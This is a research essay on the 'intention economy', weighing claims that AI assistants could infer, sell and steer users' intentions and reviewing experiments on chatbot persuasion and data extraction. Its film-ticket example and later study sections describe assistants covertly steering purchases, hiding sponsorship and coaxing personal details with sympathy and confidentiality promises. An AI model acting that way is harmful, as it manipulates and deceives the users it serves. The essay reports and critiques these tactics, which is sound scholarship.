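# The intention economy: whether AI assistants will infer, steer and sell what people intend

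## What Chaudhary and Penn argue

The intention economy is a proposed market in which companies would trade in evidence of what people plan or want to do. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, gave the term this meaning in "Beware the Intention Economy", published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on 30 December 2024. They expect the trade to run through AI assistants, which use large language models (LLMs) trained on vast amounts of text to converse with people and draw inferences from what they say. The American writer Doc Searls had already used the term for nearly the opposite idea, that markets work best when customers themselves signal what they want. He restates this idea in ProjectVRM's *The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy* (2026).

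Chaudhary and Penn start from today's market for attention. In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon remarked that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He was thinking about organisations, which have to take in a great deal of information and pass on only what matters. In *Big tech profited from our attention*, the Observer columnist John Naughton (2026) writes that Simon saw the scarcity of attention as a problem to solve, while Silicon Valley in the 1990s saw attention as a scarce good it could capture and sell.

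In the attention economy, a company attracts people's attention with free services and sells access to it to advertisers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a two-sided market in which publishers supply content, advertisers pay, and impressions, clicks and minutes on a page stand in for attention. The method is older than the web. *Push and Pull* (2024) quotes a history of the trade, which describes the basic strategy as to "draw attention with apparently free stuff and then resell it".

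Websites sell much of their advertising space through real-time bidding, an automatic auction that runs while a page loads. The site offers a space on the page, usually with some data about the visitor, and advertisers' software bids within a fraction of a second. The winner's advertisement fills the space. The winner has bought a chance that one particular person will look at it, but has to guess what that person intends to do next, based on the pages they have visited, the searches they have typed and the posts they have liked.

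People can reveal more in a conversation with an assistant than in a search query. Someone who types "flights Lisbon March" into a search engine reveals a destination and a month. The same person discussing the trip with an assistant may add that it is for a parent's birthday, that money is tight and that they are half hoping somebody will talk them out of it. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Chaudhary calls what people say, how they say it and what software can infer on the spot "far more intimate than just records of online interactions". Naughton agrees, and compares the older signals to smoke signals. He suggests that doubters ask ChatGPT for a brief profile of themselves, but this proves less than he implies, because a fluent profile can still be wrong. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* adds that an assistant with memory could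 keep a "curiosity graph", a map of how someone's questions change over time, and might use it to work out what that person does not yet know to ask.

### From attention to intention

Chaudhary and Penn define the intention economy in their abstract as "a new marketplace for behavioral and psychological data that signals intent" (quoted by the economist Timothy Taylor in *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy*, Conversable Economist, 2025). They present it as both an extension of the attention economy and a lucrative parallel to it.

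Chaudhary and Penn describe the intention economy as both a contest among firms and a market in signals of intent that no one could previously reach. They expect the early competitors to be established technology companies, which already have the data and computing infrastructure to race for a new kind of persuasive technology. The signals can be explicit ("find me a hotel in Leeds for Friday") or implicit (what the wording, timing and mood of a request reveal). In their account, these signals come from combining two techniques. The assistant draws people out with flattery fitted to the individual, which the abstract calls "sycophancy, ingratiation, and emotional infiltration". It also sorts what people say and do online into ever finer categories, which natural language makes possible in a way that clicks did not.

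Flattery has two uses in Chaudhary and Penn's argument. It makes an assistant enjoyable to talk to, which can get people to reveal more than they would type into a search engine, and it later helps the assistant use what they revealed to steer them.

According to the University of Cambridge statement, the intention economy will be the attention economy "plotted in time". A click records a single moment. Plotting attention in time means linking what caught someone's attention, and how they talked about it, to what they usually do and what they eventually chose. With enough of these records, a company can estimate what someone will choose while they are still deciding. Chaudhary expects companies to make money from intentions that last, because many are fleeting and a company that can tell the two apart knows which are worth pursuing.

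The other phrase comes from James Williams, who wrote in 2018 of technologies that affect "what they want to want". A person on a diet may want a slice of cake and also want not to want it. Ordinary advertising works mostly on the desire for cake. Chaudhary and Penn think LLMs can reach the second kind of wanting, people's lasting views about which desires they would like to act on. They call this "a higher order of user intentionality" than the attention economy touched. This is the paper's boldest claim. An assistant that persuades someone to see a film tonight changes their plan for one evening, but if it persuades them that they are the sort of person who needs a night out every week, it changes how they will judge later plans.

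### The film ticket

Chaudhary and Penn's worked example is the sale of a cinema ticket, in a passage that Conversable Economist reproduces. They begin with the attention that advertisers can already buy, either in the present, through real-time bidding on a network such as Google AdSense, or in the future, by renting next month's space on a billboard.

An LLM assistant adds two things to the list. It can sell access in the moment, with a line such as "Have you thought about seeing Spiderman tonight?" This is close to existing real-time bidding, except that advertisers bid for a turn in a conversation instead of space on a page. It can also let advertisers bid "against possible futures".

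Suppose a user once mentioned a film to the assistant and now says that work is wearing them out. The assistant has both remarks and, in Chaudhary and Penn's account, may also draw on the user's age, gender, politics and vocabulary, the cadence of their writing and how much flattery they like. Advertisers bid through a broker. The passage doesn't name any, but a film distributor or a cinema chain would be a natural bidder. They pay to make it more likely that this user, who hasn't decided anything, will go to the cinema, whereas someone renting a billboard pays for passers-by to look, whatever they intend. The assistant then chooses when and how to make the suggestion: "You mentioned feeling overworked, shall I book you that movie ticket we'd talked about?"

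That sentence uses something the user confided as a reason to spend money, and its "we" turns an earlier mention of a film into a shared plan. It also offers to make the purchase, so the user need only agree, and nothing in the wording reveals that anyone has paid for the question. Chaudhary and Penn borrow the term "market avatar" here from Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard scholar who coined "surveillance capitalism". Zuboff used it in 2019 to describe a personal assistant that steers conversation on behalf of platforms, advertisers and other third parties while appearing to serve its user.

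The passage does not specify the terms of payment. The winning bidder might pay each time the assistant raises the subject, as with an ordinary advertisement in an unusually good position, or only when the ticket sells, as with a sales commission. Either arrangement would be new in that the party taking the money also knows the user's state of mind and chooses the words.

### The argument and what it needs

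Chaudhary and Penn do not number their premises, but the case rests on four claims:

1. Assistants can infer what people intend, including intentions that people have not stated.
2. Assistants can steer people, changing what they choose or plan in favour of someone else.
3. Third parties will pay for those inferences, for the steering, or for both.
4. A handful of established firms have the means and the motive to arrange the sale.

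From these, Chaudhary and Penn conclude that a market in signals of intent will develop and shape what people intend unless governments regulate it.

Chaudhary and Penn had made the case for inference and steering at greater length seven months earlier, in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (2024). The paper collects early experiments in which LLMs guessed private facts from harmless-looking chat and a writing assistant that favored one view shifted its users' opinions. Chaudhary and Penn then extrapolate from these results to how a company might use them. A system could learn a user's style well enough to suggest phrases that feel like the user's own, and keep adjusting its suggestions until the user's opinion began to move. The experiments on inference and steering need a closer look.

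Chaudhary and Penn argue that a company whose LLM sits between people and everything they do online has the means and motive to create an intention economy, because it receives each request before any shop, newspaper or rival does. They also note that in 2023, as interest in LLMs grew, platforms restricted outside access to their users' data, which left the platforms better placed to exploit it themselves.

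The intention economy Chaudhary and Penn describe exists only when a company infers a user's intention, sells access to it and then steers the user for the buyer. Inference alone gives an assistant that understands its user well, which is what most people hope to get. Inference and payment without steering give more precise advertising, and Taylor suspects that much of the intention economy amounts to little more. A company can also steer users toward its own products without selling access to their intentions.

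In the University of Cambridge statement, Penn says that free and fair elections, a free press and fair competition are at stake. The abstract puts choosing a political candidate on the same scale as choosing a hotel, so a campaign could bid to influence an undecided voter just as a cinema could bid to sell a film ticket to someone who is tired. The statement does not explain how the press or competition would be affected, but both effects are plausible. Advertising has paid for much of the journalism on the web, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* argues that this income collapses once software reads the pages and no human sees them. A firm that owns the assistant could also steer buyers away from sellers that did not pay it or that competed with its own products. Penn adds that these developments are not necessarily bad, and puts most emphasis on the public knowing about them in time.

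### The evidence from the technology companies

Chaudhary and Penn cite remarks and products from several large firms to show that the industry is heading this way. The word "intent" or "intention" appears in nearly all of them, but it does not always mean the same thing.

The University of Cambridge statement cites a 2023 call from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for "data that expresses human intention… across any language, topic, and format". The ellipsis replaces a parenthesis that changes the meaning. In *Data Partnerships*, OpenAI gave "long-form writing or conversations rather than disconnected snippets" as examples of what it wanted. It was asking organisations for large collections of connected text to train its models, and it said it did not want sensitive or personal information. Connected text may well make a model better at understanding people, and OpenAI did write about models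 learning about human motivations, but the request is very weak evidence of a plan to sell anyone's intentions.

The remark from Shopify, which provides software for online shops, is closer to commerce. Its director of product told a conference in 2023 that chatbots were coming in "to explicitly get the user's intent". The word "explicitly" suggests that users state what they want, as they would to a good shop assistant who asked what they were looking for. Such a customer is already in the shop, and nobody else is bidding for their intent.

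Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has talked publicly about using LLMs to figure out intention and desire, according to the statement. More recently, he has used the word "intention" in a more ordinary sense. In Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), the transcript of a talk in May 2026, he predicts that people will mostly be "giving the computer your intention", meaning that they will tell it to plan a wedding or a holiday and let it carry out the work. He was explaining why the world will need many more computers, for which Nvidia sells the chips. Huang's forecast in a 2023 speech of an LLM "on the front end of just about everything" better supports Chaudhary and Penn's argument, because they fear that LLMs will take this position between people and the web.

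Apple's term "app intent" is misleading. According to Apple's *App intents*, a page of documentation for developers, it means a description of something an app can do, such as opening a document, rather than a record of what a person wants. But Apple does make the kind of prediction that Chaudhary and Penn point to. In *Donations and discovery*, it asks developers to "donate" a record of the actions people take in their apps, so that the system can predict later ones. Someone who checks the weather every morning may find the phone offering the forecast at that hour. Apple is therefore predicting each person's behaviour, which goes further than understanding requests. The phone's owner sees the prediction as a suggestion, and neither document describes an advertiser or an auction.

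Two of Chaudhary and Penn's examples come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. One is a research dataset. In *Intentonomy*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2020), some of whom worked at Facebook, sorted about 14,000 images of everyday scenes into 28 categories of motive taken from social psychology. They then measured how much the objects, the setting and any hashtags helped software predict the motive. The pictures came from the photography site Unsplash, according to *Multi-Grained Compositional Visual Clue Learning for Image Intent Recognition* (2025), and the labels describe why someone might post a picture, not what that person will do or buy next. Even so, a company that depends on advertising was trying to infer motives nobody had stated, which is closer to Chaudhary and Penn's worry than any request to a chatbot.

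The other is CICERO, an AI system announced by Meta in November 2022 that plays the board game Diplomacy at a human level. Players win by negotiating alliances and breaking them, so they must infer what their rivals secretly intend. CICERO paired a fairly small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, with a separate strategy module. The module chose a plan, and the language model wrote messages to other players to advance it. Chaudhary and Penn call this a proof of concept for steering people, and they quote the developers' warning that such an agent might learn to "nudge its conversational partner to achieve a particular objective". It is their strongest example, because one system combines inference and persuasion in pursuit of a goal that the other person does not share. However, Diplomacy players know that everyone is scheming, while people who ask an assistant about their evening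 do not expect it to scheme. The game also doesn't show whether anyone would pay to have people steered this way.

Chaudhary and Penn's most useful evidence about buyers is a Microsoft announcement that they mention in passing in the earlier paper. In February 2023 the company said it meant to create "new value for advertisers" by building LLMs into its Bing search engine. Microsoft thus openly planned to earn advertising money from conversation, although an advertisement in a chat can still be a sale of attention. The move from selling advertisements to selling intentions is Chaudhary and Penn's inference from incentives. "These companies already sell our attention," Chaudhary says in the University of Cambridge statement, and he calls forecasting and selling desires the logical next step.

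Chaudhary and Penn wrote, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist, that "at time of print, the intention economy is more aspiration than reality." Even "aspiration" overstates what their evidence shows. The firms they cite had openly aimed to understand what people want, and in Apple's case to predict it, but none of the cited remarks or products amounts to a stated ambition to sell that knowledge.

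## Two rival views: a market led by buyers, and advertising as usual

Doc Searls coined the term "intention economy" in March 2006, while in the audience at a technology conference about the attention economy. In *The Intention Economy*, an article he wrote there for *Linux Journal*, he complained that speakers kept describing markets from the seller's side. A friend had recently shown him the results of some Google ads, which had got a handful of clicks from about a hundred thousand showings. Searls thought this a wasteful way to find customers, since many people have decided to buy something before any advertisement reaches them. Buyers "come ready-made", he wrote, and in his intention economy they tell the market what they want and sellers compete to supply it.

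Searls makes a good argument that advertisers pay to track people so that they can guess at something customers could tell them. The guess is often wrong, and it rarely includes the conditions that decide a sale, such as a refusal to pay for rental insurance. A customer's request includes those conditions and comes from someone ready to buy. Customers also know things that no seller's records contain because, as Searls notes on ProjectVRM, they spend far longer using and fixing what they own than buying it. He developed the argument in a 2012 book, *The Intention Economy: When Customers Take Charge*. In January of that year, according to IAPP's *Searls* (2012), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, he forecast that customers would soon own the data that businesses collected about them.

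Companies have databases for managing their customers. Searls wanted a counterpart for customers, and in 2006 he started ProjectVRM at Harvard to promote it. VRM stands for vendor relationship management, meaning tools that let people manage their dealings with sellers. Someone who moves house, for instance, could send the new address to every company they use at once. In *Doc Searls*, an online discussion of the book (Searls and Lebkowsky, 2012), Searls compared VRM to cash, which belongs to whoever holds it and works with every seller. He insisted that no seller could provide VRM, because a tool from one shop doesn't work at the next.

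### How an intentcast works

The tool closest to the 2006 idea is the intentcast, a customer's public request for offers. ProjectVRM's *Intentcasting* gives the example of someone who needs a stroller for twins in Glasgow within three hours. Companies have long sent their suppliers requests for proposals, or RFPs, and when the project came up with its own version in 2009 it used the name "personal RFP". The example in Searls's article is a skier who needs a car in Park City, Utah. Under the later design, the request would go like this:

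| Step | What happens | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The skier asks for a four-wheel-drive car from 20 to 25 March, with no insurance and no prepaid fuel | The skier, who also keeps their name and payment details |
| Broadcast | A service working for the skier sends the request to rental firms, with terms they must accept | The service holds the request; the firms see the dates, the place and the terms, but no name |
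| Offers | The firms compete for the booking | The skier and the service see every offer; each firm knows its own |
| Purchase | The skier accepts one offer | The winning firm gets the name and payment details; the others have only an anonymous request |

The original request also included the skier's membership of loyalty schemes at Avis, Budget and Hertz. Membership might earn a better offer, but it could also identify the skier, so in the later design the service in the middle decides when to disclose it. The skier can also put the money in escrow, which proves the request is serious without revealing who made it.

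Searls calls the service a "fourth party", meaning one that works for the buyer. The service is the weak point of the design because it sees the whole request and all the replies. As a safeguard, he proposes that customers should be able to switch services, much as they can change banks.

### Why it did not take off

Developers did try to build a market led by buyers. In November 2015, ProjectVRM counted dozens of development projects in *Let’s scale #intentcasting* (2015), including 22 startups working on personal assistants and intentcasting. ProjectVRM's *On Intentcasting* (2024) named the services that had lasted, among them Craigslist, Facebook Marketplace, TaskRabbit and Thumbtack. People can post what they want on some of these sites, but each site is one company's marketplace, and the customer can't take the request to the whole market. In 2012, Searls described shopping by intentcast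 in a *Wall Street Journal* piece set ten years in the future. "In retrospect, I was wrong," Searls (2026) wrote in January, though he still thinks the forecast will come true after his lifetime.

Searls blames a lack of investment in customers' independence and a business culture that prefers captive customers. In a January 2026 post about the MyTerms standard, he also said that many of the projects went nowhere mostly because they were too early. Don Marti, a friendly critic who took part in discussions leading up to the book, offered more specific reasons. Marti (2012), in *The Intention Economy*, described going to the back of an electronics shop for a hard drive and having to walk out past "all the shiny stuff". The shop probably made little on the drive and relied on selling him something he hadn't planned to buy. He added that phone companies and banks profit from prices too confusing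 to compare. Such businesses would lose money if customers bought only what they intended.

Marti also saw a problem for buyers, who may get a worse price if they announce that they badly need a car than if they seem to be browsing. Searls's plan also requires people to put into words things about themselves that they usually know only tacitly, and the education writer Stephen Downes doubts that they can do it well. Marti's reasons explain more than bad timing does, because they would have applied as much in 2022 as in 2012.

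The project's most solid achievement is a standard for privacy terms, nicknamed MyTerms. The board of the IEEE, an engineering association, approved it on 4 November 2025. IEEE (2026) lists it as active, with a publication date of 20 January 2026 and Searls as chair of the working group. A person's software points to one or more ready-made agreements on a list kept by a neutral, non-business body. The company's software accepts one or declines. If it accepts, both sides keep a matching signed record. Of the first five draft agreements, the simplest lets the company provide the service but not share personal data with anyone else, and another covers intentcasting. InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026) reported after the launch in London that the standard aims to replace cookies.

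A company can still refuse the terms, and Marti's shopkeeper would have good reason to. The supporting work is also at an early stage. In April 2026 Searls was asking on ProjectVRM how to pay for Customer Commons, the nonprofit meant to keep the list of agreements. The following month, *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026) proposed a way for software to exchange the terms, in a draft due to expire on 21 November. Searls's intention economy is still a long way from meeting his own test for its arrival, which is that customers' voluntary signals must outperform surveillance as companies' main source of data about them.

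### An assistant of one's own

LLMs have given Searls's idea another chance to succeed. An assistant can help with Downes's problem by asking questions until a vague wish becomes a usable request. It can help with Marti's by collecting quotes from twenty firms without revealing how badly its user needs the car. In an April 2026 post, Searls took up Simon Taylor's argument that marketers have nothing left to guess when an agent has clear instructions about what to buy, at what price and on what conditions. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, argues that AI is sharply reducing the cost of finding a supplier, negotiating with it and enforcing the deal, and imagines agents that act as people's "faithful representatives".

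Searls cares most about who owns the agent. He wants people to own and run their own AI, even if they rent the underlying model from a large company. "Big AI will never be personal AI," he wrote in a June 2026 post quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 6/26/2026*. He argued that an agent that books a hotel needs authority from its user, records of what it did and some remedy if things go wrong. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law-journal article, similarly distinguishes "agenticity", an AI system's ability to act, from "agentiality", a relationship in which it authentically represents someone. A very capable assistant may have little agentiality.

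Some people have come close to what Searls wants. Pete Kaminski, whom he calls his "go-to guy on personal AI", has worked since the spring of 2026 with a small team of assistants that keep their memories and files on his own machine, under his control. But their computing power still comes from the cloud, according to Searls's ProjectVRM announcement of a talk by Kaminski. An outside company therefore processes whatever the assistants send it.

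The main objection to Searls is that most people will not set up anything like this and will use an assistant supplied by a platform. That assistant can ask the skier the same questions and get the same answers, including the dislike of insurance, then keep them on the company's servers. The company takes the place of the fourth party, so it can decide which rental firms hear about the request and charge them for the introduction. The skier could switch to another assistant, but might lose months of remembered preferences. A market can start from stated wants, as Searls hoped, and still leave buyers with no control over them. Searls recognises this danger and describes corporate assistants as "friendly suction cups on the tentacles of giants".

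The market in personal assistants grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta and the start-up Instinct both released one within two months, according to The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026). Instinct books travel, cancels subscriptions and makes phone calls for its users, who reach it by text, phone or email. In September it raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion, according to Dotson's *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (2026). 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), which includes an interview with Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, reported transactions at an annual rate of over $1 billion, about half of them in travel.

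Shinn believes that an agent funded by advertising would manipulate its users. He plans to keep Instinct free for them and charge merchants a commission, as Apple Pay and American Express do. Searls made a similar comparison in 2012, when he counted credit cards as working for the customer "to some degree", even though card companies earn more from sellers. A flat commission is better for users than an auction for their attention, but the company would still earn more from an expensive hotel than a cheap one, and nothing if the user stayed at home. If hotels could offer different commission rates, the company would also gain by steering users to whichever hotel paid the most. Chaudhary and Penn's film ticket could be sold in the same way.

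An assistant paid for by its user avoids most of this. A company whose only income is subscriptions earns nothing extra when a user picks one hotel over another, and it loses customers who suspect a sales pitch. It also has less reason to sell what it knows, although it could add a second source of income later, as cable television did by putting advertising on channels people already paid for. Cost is another difficulty. Shinn says an agent working around the clock needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as one that waits for questions. He has cut the cost enough to offer a free service, but a company that can't, and whose users won't pay, will need money from another source.

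Charging merchants also does not limit how much personal data an assistant can access. Instinct can connect to a user's email, messages, calendar, screen, audio and location, according to 智东西's *14人、估值671亿，造出Meta Muse劲敌* (2026). Searls's skier, by contrast, revealed only a date, a place and a type of car.

### Advertising as usual

In his Conversable Economist post, Timothy Taylor says he is "only partially persuaded" that the intention economy differs fundamentally from the attention economy. He points to Vance Packard's 1957 book *The Hidden Persuaders*, which described how advertisers hired psychologists to interview consumers at length and uncover motives that the consumers themselves had not noticed. The advertisers then designed campaigns around those motives, and political campaigns borrowed the method. The psychologists had to generalise from a few hundred people, whereas an assistant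 could study and persuade each user individually, but Taylor can reasonably call that an improvement in an old technique.

Advertisers have also been buying stated intentions for a long time. In 2003 the journalist John Battelle called the record of what people search for and click on a "database of intentions". Search engines were already making money from it. A hotel in Lisbon, for example, bids to appear when someone types "Lisbon hotel", and usually pays only if that person clicks. The searcher has stated an intention, the search engine sells access to it, and the hotel knows roughly what it is buying. The ambition to go further is also old. In *Marketing vs. Intention*, a Linux Journal follow-up to his first article, Searls quoted a writer who said that marketers wanted to turn attention into "monetizable intention".

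If Shoshana Zuboff is right, companies were selling predictions about people and steering their behaviour well before ChatGPT. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Zuboff, whose "market avatar" Chaudhary and Penn borrowed, described what she called behavioural futures markets, in which technology companies sell predictions of what people will do to businesses that want to profit from them. She argued that the companies also try to change people's behaviour, because a prediction is most reliable when the seller can help it come true. *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* summarises this part of her argument and quotes her description of digital advertising, voice assistants and similar technologies as an unprecedented means of "behavioral modification".

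Given these precedents, little about the intention economy is new in kind, but it could still do harm. Taylor expects AI to make persuasive messages far more individual, and he warns readers not to mistake an AI system for a friend with only their interests at heart. Even so, a government that accepted his view would probably extend its existing rules on advertising and privacy, and would not need to prepare for a new kind of market.

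### What an advertiser would be buying

Chaudhary and Penn reply that conversation reaches a higher order of intention than advertising did, because it can change which desires people want to act on. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), by the philosopher Michael Bratman, offers a way to test this. Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone can want to see a film and also want an early night, and neither desire settles what they will do. Once they have decided on the 7.30 showing, they work out how to get there, turn down a dinner that would clash, and don't reopen the question without some reason. For Bratman, intentions are parts of plans and commit the person who has them. Plans are usually incomplete, so the filmgoer may still need to choose a seat.

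A prediction involves no such commitment. A cinema might predict a 70% chance that someone will come tonight when that person hasn't thought about going. Even people's predictions about themselves are not intentions, since a dieter may fully expect to eat the cake while intending not to.

Search advertising often sells access to an intention in Bratman's sense. A person looking for a hotel in Lisbon on 14 March has probably decided to go but hasn't settled where to stay, and hotels pay for a chance to fill in that part of the plan. Searls's ready-made buyers are in the same position. An advertiser who bids based on someone's browsing history is buying only a prediction about what that person might want.

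In the film ticket example, by contrast, the tired user has not decided to go to the cinema, so there is no intention to sell. The cinema would be buying a prediction that this user will probably agree, plus a chance to turn a passing desire into a plan. This is closer to Zuboff's market than the name "intention economy" suggests, which supports the sceptics. But Bratman's account also explains why the cinema might pay well for it. A billboard can create a desire that fades by evening, but an assistant that gets the user to agree and books the seat has produced a commitment, and people who have committed to a plan tend to stop looking at alternatives.

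Bratman's later work on personal policies helps with the higher-order claim. A policy is a general intention, such as exercising every morning, that shapes many later decisions. The weekly night out that an assistant might talk someone into would be such a policy, and the cinema could benefit from it for years. Mass advertising has created policies too. De Beers spent decades teaching couples that an engagement requires a diamond ring, and many people now treat that as a rule. But De Beers could not choose a different rule for each person and argue for it in private over several months. Chaudhary and Penn's answer therefore succeeds only if assistants can do this, and if it works better than an advertising campaign.

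The three views disagree on two questions of fact. The first is whether an assistant can infer what people have not told it and change what they plan to do, clearly more than ordinary advertising does. Chaudhary and Penn's argument requires that it can, while Taylor's doubts depend on the difference being modest. The answer matters to Searls too, because his view assumes that buyers arrive with intentions of their own, not ones an assistant gave them. The second question is whether the companies that run assistants are selling third parties access to users' intentions, or influence over them. If these companies earn their money from subscriptions or flat commissions, Chaudhary and Penn's market does not exist, however well assistants infer people's intentions. If they sell advertisements matched to the topic of a conversation, the business is search advertising in a new place, as the sceptics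 would expect, unless advertisers are also paying the companies to steer users.

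## Can an assistant infer and change what people intend?

An assistant that does what Chaudhary and Penn describe must get people to talk about themselves, infer from this what they are likely to do, and then change what they do. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately. The evidence that a chatbot can change a person's choice is much stronger than the evidence that it can predict one.

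### Drawing people out

A chatbot can get personal information out of people just by asking for it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of hidden instructions. The benign chatbots only chatted. The direct ones kept asking for personal details, and the user-benefit ones answered the user's question before asking. The reciprocal ones also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Software counted the personal details in each conversation.

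All three prying strategies drew out significantly more personal information than the benign chatbot did. The direct and user-benefit chatbots got similar amounts, and both got more than the reciprocal one. But people lied more to those two. The researchers compared some participants' answers with the recruitment site's records and confirmed 40 cases of false information. In 33 of these cases, the participant had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot, and in only four to the reciprocal one. Participants trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one. The paper's abstract calls this social approach the most effective, which is true of trust and honesty but not of the amount of information collected.

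The researchers also tried a plain form, which offered a more personal chat in return for personal details. Only 24% of people gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a prying chatbot. This supports Chaudhary and Penn's claim that people disclose more in conversation. A buyer of personal data might well prefer the sympathetic chatbot's shorter but more truthful answers. However, the details people gave most often were their age, hobbies and country, which reveal little about what they plan to do.

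People might reveal more to an assistant that remembers them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a questionnaire the user had filled in, and a third had neither. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, but memory and the questionnaire summary had different effects. Five days is long for such an experiment, but people keep assistants for much longer.

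### Inferring what people will do

Inference can mean guessing a trait, understanding a request or forecasting a decision, and success at one of these says little about the others.

A trait such as age or income already exists when a model guesses it, and people leave traces of it in what they write. Zhan and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3 inferred people's location, income, age and sex. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that profiled users' demographics, interests and personality from at most half an hour of chat. When it correctly guessed that one participant had a postgraduate degree, the participant replied "you're psychic!" Another found the profile creepy even though it was partly wrong.

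Understanding a request means recognising the purpose behind someone's words. A traveller who asks for a faster way to Terminal B and one who complains that Terminal B is far away probably want the same thing. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, test whether a model gives equivalent answers to such rewordings and different answers when the purpose changes. They divide the variation in its answers into three shares:

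intent sensitivity + sensitivity to wording + remaining uncertainty = 1

Intent sensitivity is the share of variation in a model's answers that comes from differences in purpose. The remaining uncertainty is the variation that occurs when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly. A model that understands its users should have high intent sensitivity and low sensitivity to wording. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones usually had higher intent sensitivity, but the gains were uneven and often modest. The test measures consistency, so a model that misreads every version of a request in the same way could still do well on rewordings.

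Models have done worse when they had to infer shoppers' purposes from behaviour. *INTENTIONQA* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave 19 models multiple-choice questions about why someone had bought two products together, or what a customer with a given purpose would buy next. The models fell far behind people on some kinds of question. *SESSIONINTENTBENCH* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used records of Amazon shopping sessions. One task was to judge whether a shopper with a supposed intention would be interested in the next product. Ten of the models, without extra training, scored between 53% and 62%, and none beat the 62.3% that a model would get by always answering "yes".

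Today's models may do better, but a higher score on that test would not show that they can predict purchases. Crowdworkers set the correct answers by judging what seemed plausible, so a model could be marked wrong for an answer that was true of the shopper.

Forecasting a decision is a different problem, because the person has not made it yet. The tired user in the film example may go to the cinema if a friend rings, or stay at home if it rains. A useful forecast therefore gives a probability, which researchers can check against what people do. If a model gives each of a thousand users a 70% chance of going, about 700 should go. The forecast should also be more accurate than a simpler guess based on each user's browsing history or usual habits. None of the tests above included such a forecast.

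Records of conversations alone are not enough to test whether an assistant can forecast what people will buy. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 317 real conversations from the database of his company, Aiso, and used an AI system to find 67 in which people were considering a purchase. Only 18 of these included a later message from the user about the same purchase, and none recorded what anyone bought. An assistant that makes the booking itself, as Instinct does, would give its company records of both the conversation and the outcome. The company could then train and test forecasts, which most outside researchers cannot do, so the lack of evidence here is only weak evidence that such forecasting is too hard.

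### Steering a purchase

An assistant that can change people's choices has less need to predict them. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test. In it, 528 people in Britain spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, then said which they would buy. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one book, chosen at random, and to do so subtly and without lying. They estimate that switching the favoured book would have changed about 36% of choices. That figure compares steering in opposite directions, because the study had no group with a neutral assistant. The shift from what people would have chosen unaided was smaller, about 18 percentage points if the steering was equally strong in both directions. Although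 the researchers told participants that the assistant served a seller, 39% did not notice that it was steering them.

Tang and colleagues tested their chatbot with 179 people, comparing ordinary answers with answers that contained labelled or unlabelled advertisements. About half of the people shown a "sponsored" label did not notice it. With GPT-4o, people rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the ordinary ones, perhaps because some mistook the sponsored links for references. Neither this experiment nor Werner's involved a real purchase. Werner's participants made a hypothetical choice, and Tang's mostly gave their opinions of the chatbot.

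A larger experiment in early 2026 came closer to real shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running one of five leading models.

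| How participants looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, with sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

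The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people who used the persuading chatbot noticed any bias.

Moving from search to chat had little effect on its own. The instruction to persuade made the difference, and a label did not significantly weaken its effect. The persuasion seems to have worked largely by making the alternatives look worse. Readers were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached warnings to the others or described them flatly, although the researchers did not vary these tactics at random. Readers cannot tell from a "Sponsored" label on one book that the chatbot has undersold the others.

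Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion had produced real conviction, because people valued the books they had been steered towards as much as other participants valued theirs. But the lack of a significant difference also means that the chatbot did not make people measurably more likely to choose a book over a dollar.

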